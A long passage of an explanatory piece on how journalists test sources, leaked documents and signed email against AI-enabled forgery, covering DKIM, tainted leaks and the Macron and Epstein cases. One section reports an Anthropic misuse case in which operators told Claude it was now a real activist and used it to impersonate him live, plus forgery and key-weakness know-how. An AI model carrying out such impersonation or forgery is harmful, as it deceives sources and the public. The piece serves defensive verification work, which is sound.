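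The licence confirmed her name but gave the *Post* no information about Moore. Her past exposed her, and she could not entirely hide it because she was a real person with a daughter, an old job and a fundraising page. An invented source has no past, so a search for him turns up either nothing, as it does for many private people, or whatever his makers have planted. The operators of an Iranian campaign that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 gave several of their invented writers supporting social media profiles, as Mina reports in *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (2026).

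But Project Veritas had to send a person. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Endeavor to infiltrate Washington Post dates back months* (2017) reported that Phillips had been joining journalists' and political networking groups since July, four months before she approached Reinhard. Language models don't make any of that much easier. If a newsroom insists on meeting a source in person, a hoaxer still has to find someone willing to show up and be filmed.

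### Cloned writing, voices and faces

A reporter who has known a source for years tends to recognise how he writes. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), by the AI company Anthropic, describes an operation that copied a real activist's writing style. According to the report, people linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an opposition group, had Anthropic's model Claude read about 8,400 of his Telegram posts. They had an AI agent clone his account, told it in Persian that it was now that man, and used it for live political conversations with his contacts. The impersonation accounts also sent a made-up news headline to more than 30 contacts at once.

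As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The company could see what the operators did but not what the contacts suspected, so the case is better evidence that people are trying this than of how often it works. The operators also analysed an archive of nearly 52,000 messages from the conversations. If a reporter tested an old source by asking about something they had once discussed in a chat, operators with such an archive could look up the answer.

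Professional vocabulary and dialect have also become weaker evidence of who a source is. In another case in Anthropic's report, a China-based operator who knew no Arabic used Claude to try to recruit informants in Syria. Claude drafted messages in the regional dialect, translated replies as they came in, and checked the military terminology in the role of an expert. Newton's hoaxer gave himself away partly by writing worse in the chat than in his post. He could have avoided that by running his chat messages through a language model as well.

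Voices can be faked too. In 2025 someone used AI to imitate the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, in messages to at least five people, including three foreign ministers, according to a State Department cable described in Freedom of the Press Foundation's *AI impersonation in the White House*. *How a deepfake of Marco Rubio exposed the alarming ease of AI* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the impostor left voicemails, which are easier to fake than a conversation. But *AI voice deepfakes*, written by cybersecurity researchers, explains that a forger can connect a chatbot to a cloned voice to hold a convincing phone call.

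The Iranian operation made videos in which AI-generated people, styled as ordinary Iranians, spoke Persian. Those were recordings, and a live call is harder to fake. That added difficulty may not matter much when the source is a stranger. A reporter who has never seen the water technician has nothing to compare her face or voice with, so a video call could never show that she was the technician. It showed that a person existed and could answer questions without long pauses, and software can increasingly fake both. Cloning does more damage when the caller claims to be someone the reporter already knows, such as the utility's chief executive or a source they have worked with for ten years.

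The most reliable checks don't depend on how a source writes, sounds or looks. If the reporter places the call herself, to a number she found independently, a cloned voice is useless unless the forger also controls that line. The question about the sample number still works, because a forger without the log can only guess, even with a model's help. She can ask a longtime source about something they once discussed in person and never wrote down. She can also meet the source in person, which is slow and sometimes dangerous for him, but much harder to fake than the other checks.

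### Systems that hide the sender

Some newsrooms have deliberately given up most of these checks. SecureDrop is free software that lets sources send documents to a news organisation without revealing who they are, even to the journalists. The Tor Project says more than 60 major newsrooms use it. The source connects through Tor, a network that conceals where a connection comes from, and uploads the files. According to SecureDrop's documentation, the system does not record the sender's internet address and keeps only the date and time of each source's latest message. Journalists decrypt the files on a computer with no internet connection.

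The software also generates two random codenames, one for the source and one that the journalists see. The source uses the first to sign back in, read replies and send more. The newsroom can then tell, without learning the source's name, that whoever answers a question in March is probably whoever sent the files in January. It can also ask as many insider questions as the source will tolerate.

Journalists who use the system say they check the material as they would any other. John Cook, then at the news site Gawker, called this "regular old reporting" in an interview for the Tow Center's *Newsroom Practices*. Kevin Poulsen, who managed the project in its early days, said he would rather know who he was talking to, but that government surveillance had made it necessary to accept unknown sources more readily than before. He gave that interview years before AI could write a convincing leak.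 The surveillance continues, but newsrooms now have a good reason to be stricter about accepting unknown sources.

In June 2025 *The Guardian* added a messaging feature to its news app to make it easier for sources to send a first message. Every copy of the app regularly sends the newspaper meaningless encrypted messages, and a real tip takes the place of one of them, so an eavesdropper can't tell sources from ordinary readers. *CoverDrop* (2022), which described an earlier version of the design, found in workshops that whistleblowers usually made first contact by insecure means and moved to safer ones later, when it might be too late.

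In *Guardian source messaging tech bringing in ‘much higher quality’ of tips*, Tobitt (2026) interviewed Luke Hoyland, who leads the tool's developers. He said its tips were "orders of magnitude better" than those from any other platform, and partly credited a setup process made slightly awkward to deter spammers. Hoyland is praising his own team's product, and *The Guardian* won't identify any of the resulting stories because that might expose sources. Still, an awkward setup screens people without asking who they are. This benefit may not last. The newspaper also publishes advice on writing a good tip, such as including names, dates and locations. Many senders now follow it closely, and a language model could follow it just as well.

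Messages in the app can take up to an hour to arrive, so journalists can't question a source quickly there. After a few exchanges, the journalist and the source usually move to Signal or a phone call, where all the earlier questions about identity apply again.

### What the checking costs

Newton takes some comfort from the old maxims of journalism school, such as getting a second source and distrusting anything that seems too good to be true. He writes that no good reporter would have published based on one document and an unknown source. The maxims worked in his case, as the hoaxer was first stumped by an ordinary request for another human being. He also admits he is growing more worried as AI improves.

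Alexios Mantzarlis, who co-writes Indicator, a newsletter on digital deception, told him that the larger problem was the time he had spent. Fabricators can now produce evidence convincing enough to need review on a scale that was impossible before, and reviewing it takes reporters away from real leads. Mantzarlis guessed that this hoax was a prank, but he pointed out that Russian influence operations waste journalists' time on purpose.

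They are both right, since the maxims keep a false story out of the paper but don't give back the weekend spent on it. Since 2017, more of the work has shifted from the hoaxer to the newsroom. Phillips occupied two reporters, a researcher and a camera crew for parts of two weeks, but Project Veritas had paid for months of her preparation. Newton's hoaxer did hardly any work and could send the same files to as many reporters as he liked.

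A newsroom can save time by asking the quick questions first. Newton needed only one message to ask for a colleague, but he sent it after reading 18 pages. If he had sent it on Saturday, he might never have opened the paper. But asking that early might also have driven away a frightened engineer with a true story.

Many supposed warning signs fit real whistleblowers equally well. Sceptics laughed at the Reddit poster for saying he was on library wifi, but BBC News' *A guide to using SecureDrop* tells sources to use public wifi, and *Secure Drop*, from the newsroom Documented, suggests a café or library. Prose that sounds like AI is also weak evidence of a fake source. A Slashdot commenter argued that a leaker worried about being traced might well have a chatbot rephrase his post to disguise his style. Mina describes security-linked operators using AI to identify the people behind anonymous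 accounts, so this would be a sensible precaution.

Giving a name is even riskier, because the authorities can seize whatever a reporter keeps. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Brought to you by leaks* reports that federal agents raided the home of *Washington Post* journalist Hannah Natanson and took terabytes of data, purportedly to help prosecute leakers. The foundation's *FPF 2025 Impact Report* (2025) records almost 30% more press freedom violations in the United States in 2025 than in 2024. Newton's hoaxer said he would not risk handing over personal information, and real sources often have good reason to say the same.

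Reporters can reduce the danger by asking for proof of access before proof of identity. They can look at a payslip on a video call without saving a copy, or meet the technician without writing down her surname. This takes longer than asking for a LinkedIn profile and leaves the newsroom with less evidence to show its lawyers if the utility sues.

Sources also have to check who they are talking to. Drop Site News' *A Third Party Breached The Intercept’s Signal Tip Line* (2026) reported that, from at least February 2026, an impostor posed as The Intercept's intake desk on X and pointed people to a Signal username that the site had once listed on its tips page. The account posted about 100 times between February and May and was still active in July. The Intercept's lawyer said the site had received no information that any source was compromised. But as newsrooms ask strangers for badges and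 names more routinely, whistleblowers will be less suspicious of an impostor who does the same.

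## Testing whether a document or email is genuine

A reporter who trusts the water technician still has to examine the memo. She usually starts with checks that nobody outside the newsroom will notice. She calls the supposed author last, because the utility will then know that the newspaper has the memo.

### The original file and its metadata

The reporter first asks for the file in the form the technician received it. A photograph of a screen preserves only what the screen showed. A word-processor file also holds metadata, which is information about how the file was made, such as dates, author names and software. An email should come straight from the mailbox with its full headers, the lines of routing and signature data that mail programs normally hide. If the technician presses "forward", her program writes a new message and drops most of those lines. She may have good reason to send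 less, since the utility could use metadata to identify her. A forger can give the same reason for sending a photograph, so the main effect of a missing original is that the reporter can run fewer tests.

Before opening the file, the reporter stores an untouched copy and computes its hash, a short string of characters calculated from the file's contents. Changing even one comma in the file produces a completely different string. If she gives the hash to the newspaper's lawyer that day and the utility later accuses the paper of doctoring the memo, a matching hash shows that the file has not changed since. It does not show whether the memo was forged or altered before the reporter received it.

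The reporter reads the metadata mainly for contradictions. The memo may carry a date in March while the file's creation date is last Thursday. That could mean that somebody forged it that day, or that the technician saved a fresh copy to remove her own name. Consistent metadata is weak evidence, because anyone can edit these fields with free software. A forger with an AI agent doesn't need to know which fields exist, because the agent can fill in the manager's name, the right software version and a believable series of editing dates. The reporter can still check the fields against other sources. If one names an author, she can find out whether that person worked at the utility in March.

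### A forged intelligence report, phrase by phrase

Comparing a document with known genuine ones catches many forgeries, and the journalist Ken Klippenstein has published an unusually detailed example. In October 2024 the Israeli reporter Ben Caspit showed his more than 400,000 followers on X what looked like a highly classified US intelligence assessment. According to the document, Israel had planned to strike Iran but called the attack off under pressure from the Biden administration. Klippenstein had published real leaked US documents about Israel the week before, so a second leak seemed plausible. In *A Forged US Intelligence Report is Circulating*, he listed 25 faults in the new document.

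The best clues are the classification markings, which no single country could have produced in that combination. One marking, "REL TO USA", means the author may release the report to the United States, which implies that another country wrote it. But other markings were American ones that neither Britain nor Israel uses, and one barred foreigners from seeing the information at all.

Klippenstein also objected to the vocabulary. The forger wrote that intelligence "reveals" something, where an American analyst would write "indicates", and mentioned "bunker-buster" munitions, where the genuine documents named types of missile. The forger also gave times of day without a time zone, hyphenated "cyber-attack" inconsistently, and named the air bases Ramat David and Ovda, while the authentic documents named Hatserim, Ramat David and Ramon.

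Some of the 25 objections are weak on their own. Klippenstein called "18 October 2024" a European date, but the American armed forces routinely put the day first. A long list of possible faults will also flag some genuine documents. If each kind of oddity appeared by chance in one in twenty genuine reports, independently of the others, about 72% of genuine reports would contain at least one of the 25. A genuine report with a dozen would be extremely rare. An editor should therefore count the faults and give most weight to those, like the contradictory markings, that have no innocent explanation.

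Critics wrongly questioned documents about surveillance equipment that The Intercept had published because they thought the dates in the classification markings were wrong. The Intercept (2015) replied with a genuine example, a document from 15 July 2010 whose classification block carried the date 27 June 2010. The later date is when officials created the document, and the earlier one is the date of the source or guide they used to classify it. Someone who assumed the two dates should match would have rejected a genuine leak.

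Klippenstein thinks forgeries are "surprisingly easy to spot", but he can judge only from the ones he has caught, and this one was careless. A language model could have removed most of its faults if the forger had given it the genuine documents, which Klippenstein had put online himself, and asked it to match their phrasing. His list would now help the next forger too, as a reader commented under the article.

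The US Department of State wrote in an early 1980s paper that the quality of Soviet forgeries of American documents varied greatly with the time the forgers spent and their intended audience, but that expert analysis could unmask even the best. Forgers are no longer much constrained by time. Some forgeries also stayed in use after they were exposed. A fake US Army manual first surfaced in a Turkish newspaper in 1975, and an attempt to circulate it within the Philippine government led to its exposure later that year, but a Maltese newspaper still used it in 1982.

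### Records, colleagues and the supposed author

After the format, the reporter checks the memo's incidental facts, such as whether the head of the laboratory held that job in March and whether the school was open on the day of the supposed sampling visit. One impossible detail can be enough to expose a forgery, as it was with Hitler's jubilee telegram. Passing these checks is weaker evidence that the memo is genuine, because a forger can have a language model check every name, title and weekday against public information. Details the forger could not have looked up are stronger evidence. For example, the utility may number its memos in a register that only its staff can open, and its leave calendar may show that the manager was in hospital on the day he supposedly wrote the memo.

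People who write or receive such memos know habits that appear in no style guide. A retired laboratory supervisor might notice that staff always refer to schools by site number, or that nobody sends this kind of complaint on paper. A model trained on public text will miss some of these habits unless the forger gives it internal examples. Klippenstein judged the format of the genuine intelligence reports and also checked them with a source in the intelligence community. Consulting an expert carries a risk, because he may tell the utility. A reporter can reduce that risk by showing him one paragraph instead of the whole memo. She should write down exactly what he confirmed so that nobody later overstates it, as CBS overstated what its examiner had confirmed.

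The last step is to ask the manager whether he wrote it. If he admits to a memo that embarrasses him, the question is largely settled, because he has nothing to gain from a false confession. A denial is much weaker evidence, and a refusal to discuss internal papers is hardly evidence at all. The reporter can learn more from a narrow request, such as asking the utility for the memo that really has that reference number. If the utility is a public body, she may be able to demand it under freedom of information law. Better writing won't help a forger pass this test, but he can undermine it by choosing a supposed author who is dead, like Killian, or one whom nobody will believe.

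### How a mail server signs an email

Suppose the technician also has an email in which the manager sent the memo to the head of the laboratory. The reporter can then use a test in which good writing gives a forger no advantage. Many mail servers attach a cryptographic signature to each outgoing message under a standard called DomainKeys Identified Mail, or DKIM. Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy (2011), in *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures*, set out the procedure:

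1. The utility's server computes a hash of the message body, including attachments. It may first standardise the spacing, so that trivial changes in transit don't matter.
2. It writes this hash into a new header field, together with the utility's domain name and a label, called a selector, that identifies the key.
3. It computes a second hash over the headers it has chosen to sign, typically the sender, subject and date among them, and over the new field itself. Because that field contains the first hash, the second one depends on the body as well.
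4. It signs the second hash with a private key that only the domain's operators should have, and adds the signature to the new field.
5. Anyone with the complete email can look up the matching public key in the domain's DNS records, the public directory that computers use to find a domain's servers. They recompute both hashes and check the signature against them.

Most DKIM keys use RSA. The operator picks two large secret prime numbers and publishes their product, N, with a second number, e. The operator then uses the primes to derive a private number, d. Leaving aside some padding, the server signs a hash h by computing s = h^d mod N, the remainder when h^d is divided by N. A reporter's software computes s^e mod N and checks whether the result is h. The software needs only the public numbers N and e, but signing requires d. The known way to get d from the public numbers is to factor N into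 its primes, which is practically impossible if N is long enough.

If the manager's email passes the signature check, the utility's server signed those words and that attachment, and nobody has changed them since. But the standard lets a server sign only the first part of a body, and anyone could then add text below that part without breaking the signature, so the reporter should check for that setting.

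### What a signature leaves open

A valid signature does not show who typed the message. It could have been the account holder, an assistant who knows the password, or an intruder. In a comment on the blog Cryptography Engineering (2020), a reader who runs a mail server said he could send a validly signed email from any address on that server. The only thing the standard requires a successful check to report is a domain name, which identifies an organisation, not a person.

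A valid signature also doesn't show that the message is true, since a manager can lie in a signed email. The set of emails may be incomplete too. The technician could hand over the manager's complaint but leave out the laboratory's reply, sent the next morning with twelve months of test results attached. The newspaper's story would then be wrong even though every email it had would pass the test.

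Spam Resource's *DKIM replay attacks and what to do about them* (2022) describes how someone can take a signed message sent to one person and resend it to a million others with the signature intact. So a validly signed email in a politician's mailbox doesn't prove that its author wrote to that politician.

A missing signature means much less than a valid one. Signing is optional, and servers generally sign mail as it leaves, so the copy in the sender's "sent" folder usually has no signature. Mailing lists and mail programs often alter a message slightly, which invalidates the signature because the hashes no longer match. Crocker and colleagues note that there is no general way to tell whether an invalid signature was ever valid, and recommend treating it as missing. If the utility signs all its mail and the technician says she exported this message directly from her inbox, the reporter should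 ask why the signature is missing, but shouldn't reject the email on that ground alone.

### The dispute over old keys

DKIM was designed to stop spammers from impersonating other senders, so its signatures only needed to hold for a few hours or days. The standard lists message archiving among the uses it was not designed for. Journalists later began using the signatures to check leaked emails. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University who writes the blog Cryptography Engineering, lists several cases. WikiLeaks displayed the DKIM status of each email stolen from John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign. ProPublica checked emails attributed to one of Donald Trump's lawyers in 2017, and AP checked leaked emails linking a Russian lawyer to Donald Trump Jr. in 2018.

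Checking an old email requires the public key its provider used at the time. Providers replace their keys from time to time, but people archive the public ones. Google used a single key from 2012 to 2016. In 2020 the security researcher Rob Graham used an archived copy of it to verify a 2015 email reportedly taken from a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son Hunter.

Green considers this a mistake that mail providers should correct. In November 2020 he asked Google to replace its keys regularly and publish the old private keys. Anyone could then forge a validly signed "2015" email from any Google user, so a signature on a stolen message from that year would not prove the message was genuine. He argues that DKIM rewards theft, because whoever guesses a password gets a mailbox full of private emails and proof of their authenticity to show to a blackmail victim or a newspaper. He adds that customers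 never asked for that proof, and that people who want their messages to be provable can sign them separately.

Readers of the blog objected. One, who said he was an author of DKIM, called lasting signatures "a nice accident" and thought them useful in cases such as employee misconduct. Another pointed out that there was no evidence that DKIM had increased email theft, and that it protects people from blackmail with forged emails. A third worried that a blackmailer could use an old key to forge an email and threaten to release it, and that people would take the valid signature as proof that it was genuine.

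Green has the stronger case on consent. Neither he nor his critics offered data on whether the signatures encourage theft. Since 2020, AI has mostly weakened his argument. When a convincing fake mailbox took months of work, an innocent person could point to that effort as a reason to doubt it. Faking a mailbox now takes little work, and the lack of valid signatures is one of the few technical grounds an accused person has for disputing it. If the old keys are public, a forger can sign every message in the mailbox.

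Some operators of small domains have published their expired DKIM private keys. The owner of rya.nc has run a script that replaces the key every day and publishes the old one. diziet released a tool that lets other administrators do the same (*DKIM*, 2023). *KeyForge* (Specter, Park and Green) proposes replacing DKIM's signatures with ones designed to become forgeable after a while.

A reporter who receives old email therefore has to check whether the domain publishes its expired keys. She also has a reason to record a hash of each message with an outside timestamping service on the day it arrives. If the private key becomes public a month later, she can still show that she had the signed email while the key was secret. Green acknowledged this gap in his plan but thought it unimportant because the messages he most wants to protect have been in mailboxes for years.

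Forgers can sometimes get a key that its owner never meant to publish. Between 2006 and 2008, a fault in Debian, a widely used operating system for servers, limited it to generating 32,768 different keys of each type, and researchers soon listed them all. *DKIM was introduced at a very unlucky time* (robin, 2026) reports a scan of the million most popular domains, which found 96 still publishing such keys, including those of a major standards organisation and a government's health department. Anyone can forge validly signed mail from these domains. The scan also found 18 domain records that contained the private key, apparently by mistake, and 2,508 keys shorter than 1,024 bits.

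A key's length matters because short keys are easier to split into primes, and AI has lowered the cost of doing so. In September 2026 engineers using AI systems factored two record RSA numbers, one of them 896 bits long. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) estimates that breaking a 1,024-bit key takes about $30 million in computing time. In November, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that AI agents had found two ways to make such attacks cheaper, while keys of 2,048 bits or more remained secure. An ordinary hoaxer can't spend anything like $30 million, but a government might, since one broken key would let it forge signed emails from anyone at a domain for as long as the key was in use.

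The longer keys may not stay secure indefinitely. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that US security agencies announced on 2 December 2026 that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use, though without an immediate and widespread threat. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers had found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models, but did not name the systems. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, called for an urgent re-evaluation of earlier projections about cryptographic security. These announcements don't give a newsroom grounds to distrust a 2,048-bit signature today, but they make the dated hash more valuable, because a signature stops being good evidence once someone can forge it.

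### 22,000 of Hunter Biden's emails

In 2022, *The Washington Post* tested DKIM on a whole archive, a portable drive that supposedly held a copy of the data from the laptop that Hunter Biden, according to store records, had left at a repair shop in April 2019. *Here's how The Post analyzed Hunter Biden's laptop* (Timberg, Viser and Hamburger, 2022) describes the examination. The two experts were Green and Jake Williams, a forensics specialist who had worked for the National Security Agency.

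The drive contained 286,000 user files, including nearly 129,000 emails. The experts verified the signatures on nearly 22,000 of the emails, or about 17%, according to a *Post* passage quoted in emptywheel's *What that Report Purportedly Authenticating the “Hunter Biden” “Laptop” Really Said* (2022). Green and two students verified only 1,828. The laptop's mail program had altered many messages while downloading their attachments, so the hashes didn't match. Williams verified many more by using software to reverse the changes. Some 20,000 emails failed for one expert and passed for the other, which is a good reason not to treat a failed check as a sign of forgery.

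The remaining emails either had no usable signature or had damage that Williams could not repair. People had also copied and opened the drive repeatedly over the years, which ruined files that might have revealed tampering. The Star Tribune's *2 experts used email headers to determine veracity* quotes Williams as writing that "several key pieces of evidence useful in discovering tampering were not available". Neither expert found clear evidence of tampering, but without those files they could not rule it out.

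The verified messages included some about Hunter Biden's dealings with CEFC, a Chinese energy company that paid him nearly $5 million. The experts could not authenticate the "Big Guy" email, which his father's opponents had emphasized most. It may well be genuine, but the experts could not tell from the drive alone. Another recipient's copy might have settled the question.

For its own stories, the *Post* checked whether the experts had verified each email and whether outside information confirmed it. Records from the Swedish government confirmed emails about office space that Biden had rented. Bank documents obtained by Senate investigators supported others. Checking emails against outside records was slower than running software over a drive, but it worked on emails with no signature and gave the reporters evidence that the messages' contents were true.

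Two later examinations relied more on the quantity of personal material. Investigators commissioned by CBS News examined another copy and found no sign of tampering and no new files from after April 2019, though some other copies in circulation did have later additions. The investigators thought it would be "difficult, if not impossible to fabricate" such a build-up of everyday files, including identity documents and a voicemail, Snopes (2022) reported. The Washington Examiner's *Hunter Biden’s laptop is 100% authentic, forensic examination concludes* cites Dimitrelos, an expert the Examiner commissioned, who said that DKIM was only part of authenticating email and pointed to hundreds of identifiers tying the laptop to Biden.

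Dimitrelos is right about DKIM. But evidence that Biden used the laptop doesn't prove that every file on a copy of it is his, as the headline's "100%" implies. The sheer number of files is also weaker evidence than it was in 2022, because AI can now produce years of believable receipts, chats and family photographs, and agents can give the files consistent dates. They can't put matching entries into a bank's records or the phone of someone who received a message.

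### Evidence the forger does not hold

The tests therefore differ mainly in who controls the evidence. The best evidence is a record that an unconnected person or organisation made at the time and still holds, provided the reporter gets it directly and not from the source. A valid DKIM signature comes next. It is part of the email itself, but making one requires a key that a forger normally doesn't have. It is much weaker evidence if the key is weak or public. The supposed author's answer is harder to rank, because an admission can be as strong as a bank record, while a denial proves little.

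Format, wording and publicly checkable facts rank below these. Checking them still exposes careless forgers, but a memo can pass simply because its maker had good examples or a good model. Metadata ranks last because a forger can write all of it. This ranking leaves out watermarks and AI detectors because a manager may have used a chatbot to draft a genuine memo.

For the water story, the most useful document may be the courier's log for March, if an outside courier collects samples from schools. The log wasn't leaked, and the courier company keeps it in its own office, so someone forging the memo would have had no way to change it.

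## Document dumps that mix real and forged files

Researchers call a release that mixes forged or altered files with genuine stolen ones a tainted leak. Suppose the technician sends the newspaper a copy of the laboratory's whole shared drive instead of a single memo, and 9,995 of its 10,000 files are genuine. The reporter opens a few dozen, recognises staff names and invoice numbers, and rightly concludes that the drive came from the utility. This inclines her to trust the memo about the skipped lead tests too, although somebody forged it last week and added it to the folder.

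Anyone who forges an entire drive has to get thousands of files right. If each forged file had a one-in-twenty chance of containing a mistake the reporter would notice, she would find at least one in her first 100 files more than 99% of the time, and would then distrust the rest. Someone who adds five forgeries to a real drive has only five chances to make a mistake, and he can copy the letterhead and tone from genuine memos in the same folder. The source will pass any test of access, because whoever copied the drive really had access. The utility can't deny that the drive is real, and if it calls one memo a fake, it will sound like a guilty company denying the most damaging page.

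### How forgers rewrote David Satter's report

The clearest evidence of how forgers mix fake files with real ones comes from a case in which researchers had the originals. *Tainted Leaks* (Hulcoop, Scott-Railton and colleagues, 2017), a study from the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, examined documents stolen from David Satter, a journalist and Kremlin critic whom Russia had banned in 2013. On 7 October 2016 Satter clicked on a fake Google security warning and typed his password into an imitation of Google's login page. He had temporarily switched off two-step login, which would probably have protected him. Fifteen days later CyberBerkut, a self-described group of pro-Russian hackers, posted several of his documents online.

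The researchers saw signs of tampering in only one document. It was Satter's report for the National Endowment for Democracy, an American foundation, about an investigative project at Radio Liberty, a US government-funded broadcaster. It listed 14 articles, all from Radio Liberty, on history, economics and politics. The forgers deleted or changed the references to Radio Liberty, so that one station's project looked like a secret campaign across the Russian press. They added ten articles from other outlets, mostly about corruption among Vladimir Putin's associates, and repeatedly inserted the work of Alexei Navalny, the opposition leader. They also adjusted the dates and totals to fit the longer list.

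Nearly all of the ten added articles were real, but the document falsely claimed that Satter had paid for them. A fact-checker who looked up the articles might have taken their existence as confirmation of the document. The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti cited the document as evidence of "over 20" reports meant to discredit Putin and his circle, and gave airtime to sources who claimed that the CIA was trying to start a revolution.

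One added entry described an article by the journalist Elena Vinogradova that the newspaper *Vedomosti* would supposedly publish on 24 or 25 October, after the leak. The researchers suspected that the forgers had learned about the article through surveillance. But the researchers never found such an article, so the forgers may have invented it.

CyberBerkut had done the same to the Open Society Foundations, a grant-maker that also helps fund the Citizen Lab. In November 2015 it published altered copies of the foundations' documents. The site DC Leaks later released the same documents unaltered, and *Foreign Policy* magazine noticed the differences. Hulcoop and colleagues confirmed them against originals from the foundations' IT staff. Someone had inserted Navalny's anti-corruption foundation into a budget, a funding strategy and a paper on Russia's law on non-governmental organisations. The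 forgers carelessly put a dollar amount in the column for approval dates and, in another document, left "an" in front of "news sites".

A reporter who noticed those two slips would probably have taken them for clerical errors. The originals proved the forgery, but reporters rarely have them. Satter cooperated, but other victims of theft may refuse to release a sensitive document to show how it was altered. In these cases, the forgers mostly smeared third parties such as Navalny, who had no originals to show. Hulcoop and colleagues point out that someone in that position may not know which parts of a document are false, beyond those about himself.

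The researchers also used the shortened web link in Satter's phishing email to find others that the same operators had probably made. The service numbered its links in sequence, so they tried about 4,000 neighbouring addresses for each email and identified 218 targets with ties to at least 39 countries. About a fifth worked in civil society, and more than half of those were journalists. The researchers found overlaps with groups that others had tied to Russia but no conclusive connection to a government agency. In *Tainted Leaks*, the security writer Schneier (2017) noted that he had described such tampering as a theoretical threat only a year earlier.

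### The Macron leaks

Less than three weeks before the Citizen Lab published its study, someone tried the technique on a French presidential election. Jeangène Vilmer (2019) describes the attempt in detail, and openly admires the French response, in *The “Macron Leaks” Operation*, written for the Atlantic Council and a research institute of the French armed forces ministry.

The operation began with two forged documents released on their own. An anonymous user posted them on Wednesday 3 May 2017, two hours before the final televised debate. They suggested that Emmanuel Macron had a company in Nevis and a secret offshore bank account. His opponent, Marine Le Pen, alluded to such an account on air. Researchers and news organisations exposed both as fabrications within about two days.

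The larger release was harder to sort out. Hackers had broken into the email accounts of at least five of Macron's colleagues, and on Friday evening links to 15 gigabytes of stolen data appeared online, including 21,075 emails. Campaigning had to stop at midnight, and the vote was on Sunday. The hackers had forged some of the messages, including one with the line "don't forget to buy c. for the boss", which was meant to suggest cocaine. A folder named "Macron_201705" held business papers from 2002, when Macron was a student. None of them concerned him, but the folder's name alone started a rumour that he was working with the Islamic State.

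Some of the fakes apparently came from the campaign itself. Its digital manager, Mounir Mahjoubi, said his team had expected the thefts and filled false accounts with false documents to waste the hackers' time. According to DW, the fakes were also meant to embarrass anyone who went looking for embarrassing material. One likely example is an email about replacing Airbus military aircraft with Boeing ones, copied to a "Bill Trumendous" at the CIA, a character in a French spy comedy. Without a clue like this, outsiders mostly have to rely on the campaign to say which fakes were its own.

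One of Macron's colleagues later admitted that the obvious fakes also "allowed us to pass off real emails as fakes", a small-scale example of the liar's dividend. The colleague cited an authentic message about laying off as many employees as possible after 5 May. A journalist who investigated the files for a year estimated that only about 80% were genuine.

WikiLeaks helped spread the files that night and told its followers, "It is not economically feasible to fabricate the whole." In 2017 that was a good reason to think much of the collection was real, but it didn't show that any particular email could be trusted.

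Macron's team alerted the broadcasting regulator at 10 p.m., and by 11:30 the regulator was asking television and radio stations not to repeat election material from online platforms. At 11:56, four minutes before the pre-election silence began, the campaign announced that the leakers had mixed many false documents with authentic ones. On Saturday the electoral commission asked all media not to report the contents and reminded them that spreading false information could be a crime. Most of the traditional press agreed to wait. *Le Monde* told readers that it would publish any revelations once it had investigated them and would not let anonymous actors manipulate it.

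When journalists went through the files, they found memos, bills, table reservations and an account of how the campaign had raised its money, but nothing illegal. CSIS's *The Macron Leaks* concludes that a few poor forgeries, together with a press and public that had learned from the 2016 American election, discredited the whole operation. A forged file can also make people distrust the real ones around it. The real files were harmless this time, but if they had contained a scandal, the same forgeries would have helped Macron dismiss it, and the French would have voted before any newspaper had sorted the emails. The legal silence also made it easier for French newsrooms to wait than it was for American newsrooms offered files hacked from the 2024 Trump campaign.

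France took eight years to name a culprit officially. The Foreign Ministry's *Attribution of cyber attacks on France to the Russian military intelligence service* (2025) accused Russian military intelligence of using the hacking group APT28 to try to destabilise the 2017 elections. The statement does not explain who forged which email.

### The Epstein letter to Larry Nassar

A forgery can also end up in a genuine archive that no one has tampered with. On 23 December 2025 the US Justice Department released about 30,000 pages of records about Jeffrey Epstein. They included a handwritten letter, signed "J. Epstein", to Larry Nassar, the former gymnastics team doctor who is in prison for sexually abusing athletes. The writer hinted that he was about to kill himself and claimed that "our president" shared their taste for young girls. Donald Trump was president when Epstein died in August 2019.

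The department had posted the letter and its envelope early that morning without explanation, according to Malashenko (2025), in *DoJ DENIES Epstein Letter To Larry Nassar Mentioning 'Our President' Is Real*. At 1:30 p.m. it said it was looking into the letter's validity. Two hours later it declared the letter fake, citing the FBI. It gave three reasons. The handwriting did not appear to match Epstein's. The postmark was from northern Virginia, three days after his death, though he had been in jail in New York. The return address omitted his jail's name and the inmate number required on outgoing prison mail.

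The department answers to Trump, so some readers were bound to distrust a denial that suited him. But they can check two of its reasons for themselves. An FBI document from July 2020 records a postmark of 13 August 2019 and a return address at "Manhattan Correctional", but the jail was called the Metropolitan Correctional Center. Slow handling might explain the late date, but not why the letter was postmarked in Virginia.

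The handwriting evidence is weaker. The 2020 document contains a request for the FBI laboratory to compare the letter with samples from Epstein's cell, but Axios' *Epstein letter to Larry Nassar is fake, Justice Department says* (2025) could not establish whether the department's conclusion came from that request. FOX 2 Detroit's *Epstein files* (2025) reported that the FBI referred the station's questions back to the department, and that nobody had released a handwriting analysis by that evening. The letter is very probably fake, and the main evidence for this is the envelope.

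A genuine record had already misled reporters about the letter. An AP story carried by Fortune (2023) described it as Epstein's own, but AP had a prison email about the letter, not the letter itself. In the email, the investigator who found it in the mail room wrote that "it appeared he mailed it out" and that it had come back. The investigator was guessing who had sent it. The jail's custody records, which FOX 2 Detroit cites, show that the letter reached the mail room but not who wrote it. Similarly, the court file in the Tupac Shakur case showed that someone had submitted the FBI reports, but not that the reports were genuine.

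When the department released more files in January 2026, it warned that they might include fake documents because "everything that was sent to the FBI by the public was included" (Michigan Public, 2026). Forgers have since imitated the released files without getting anything into the archive. Particle News' *France uncovers Russia-linked operation falsely tying Macron to Epstein* describes doctored screenshots of emails that accompanied an AI-dubbed video. French officials said the real files contained no such emails. A reporter can check such a screenshot fairly quickly by looking for the original in the public collection.

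### What a random check can miss

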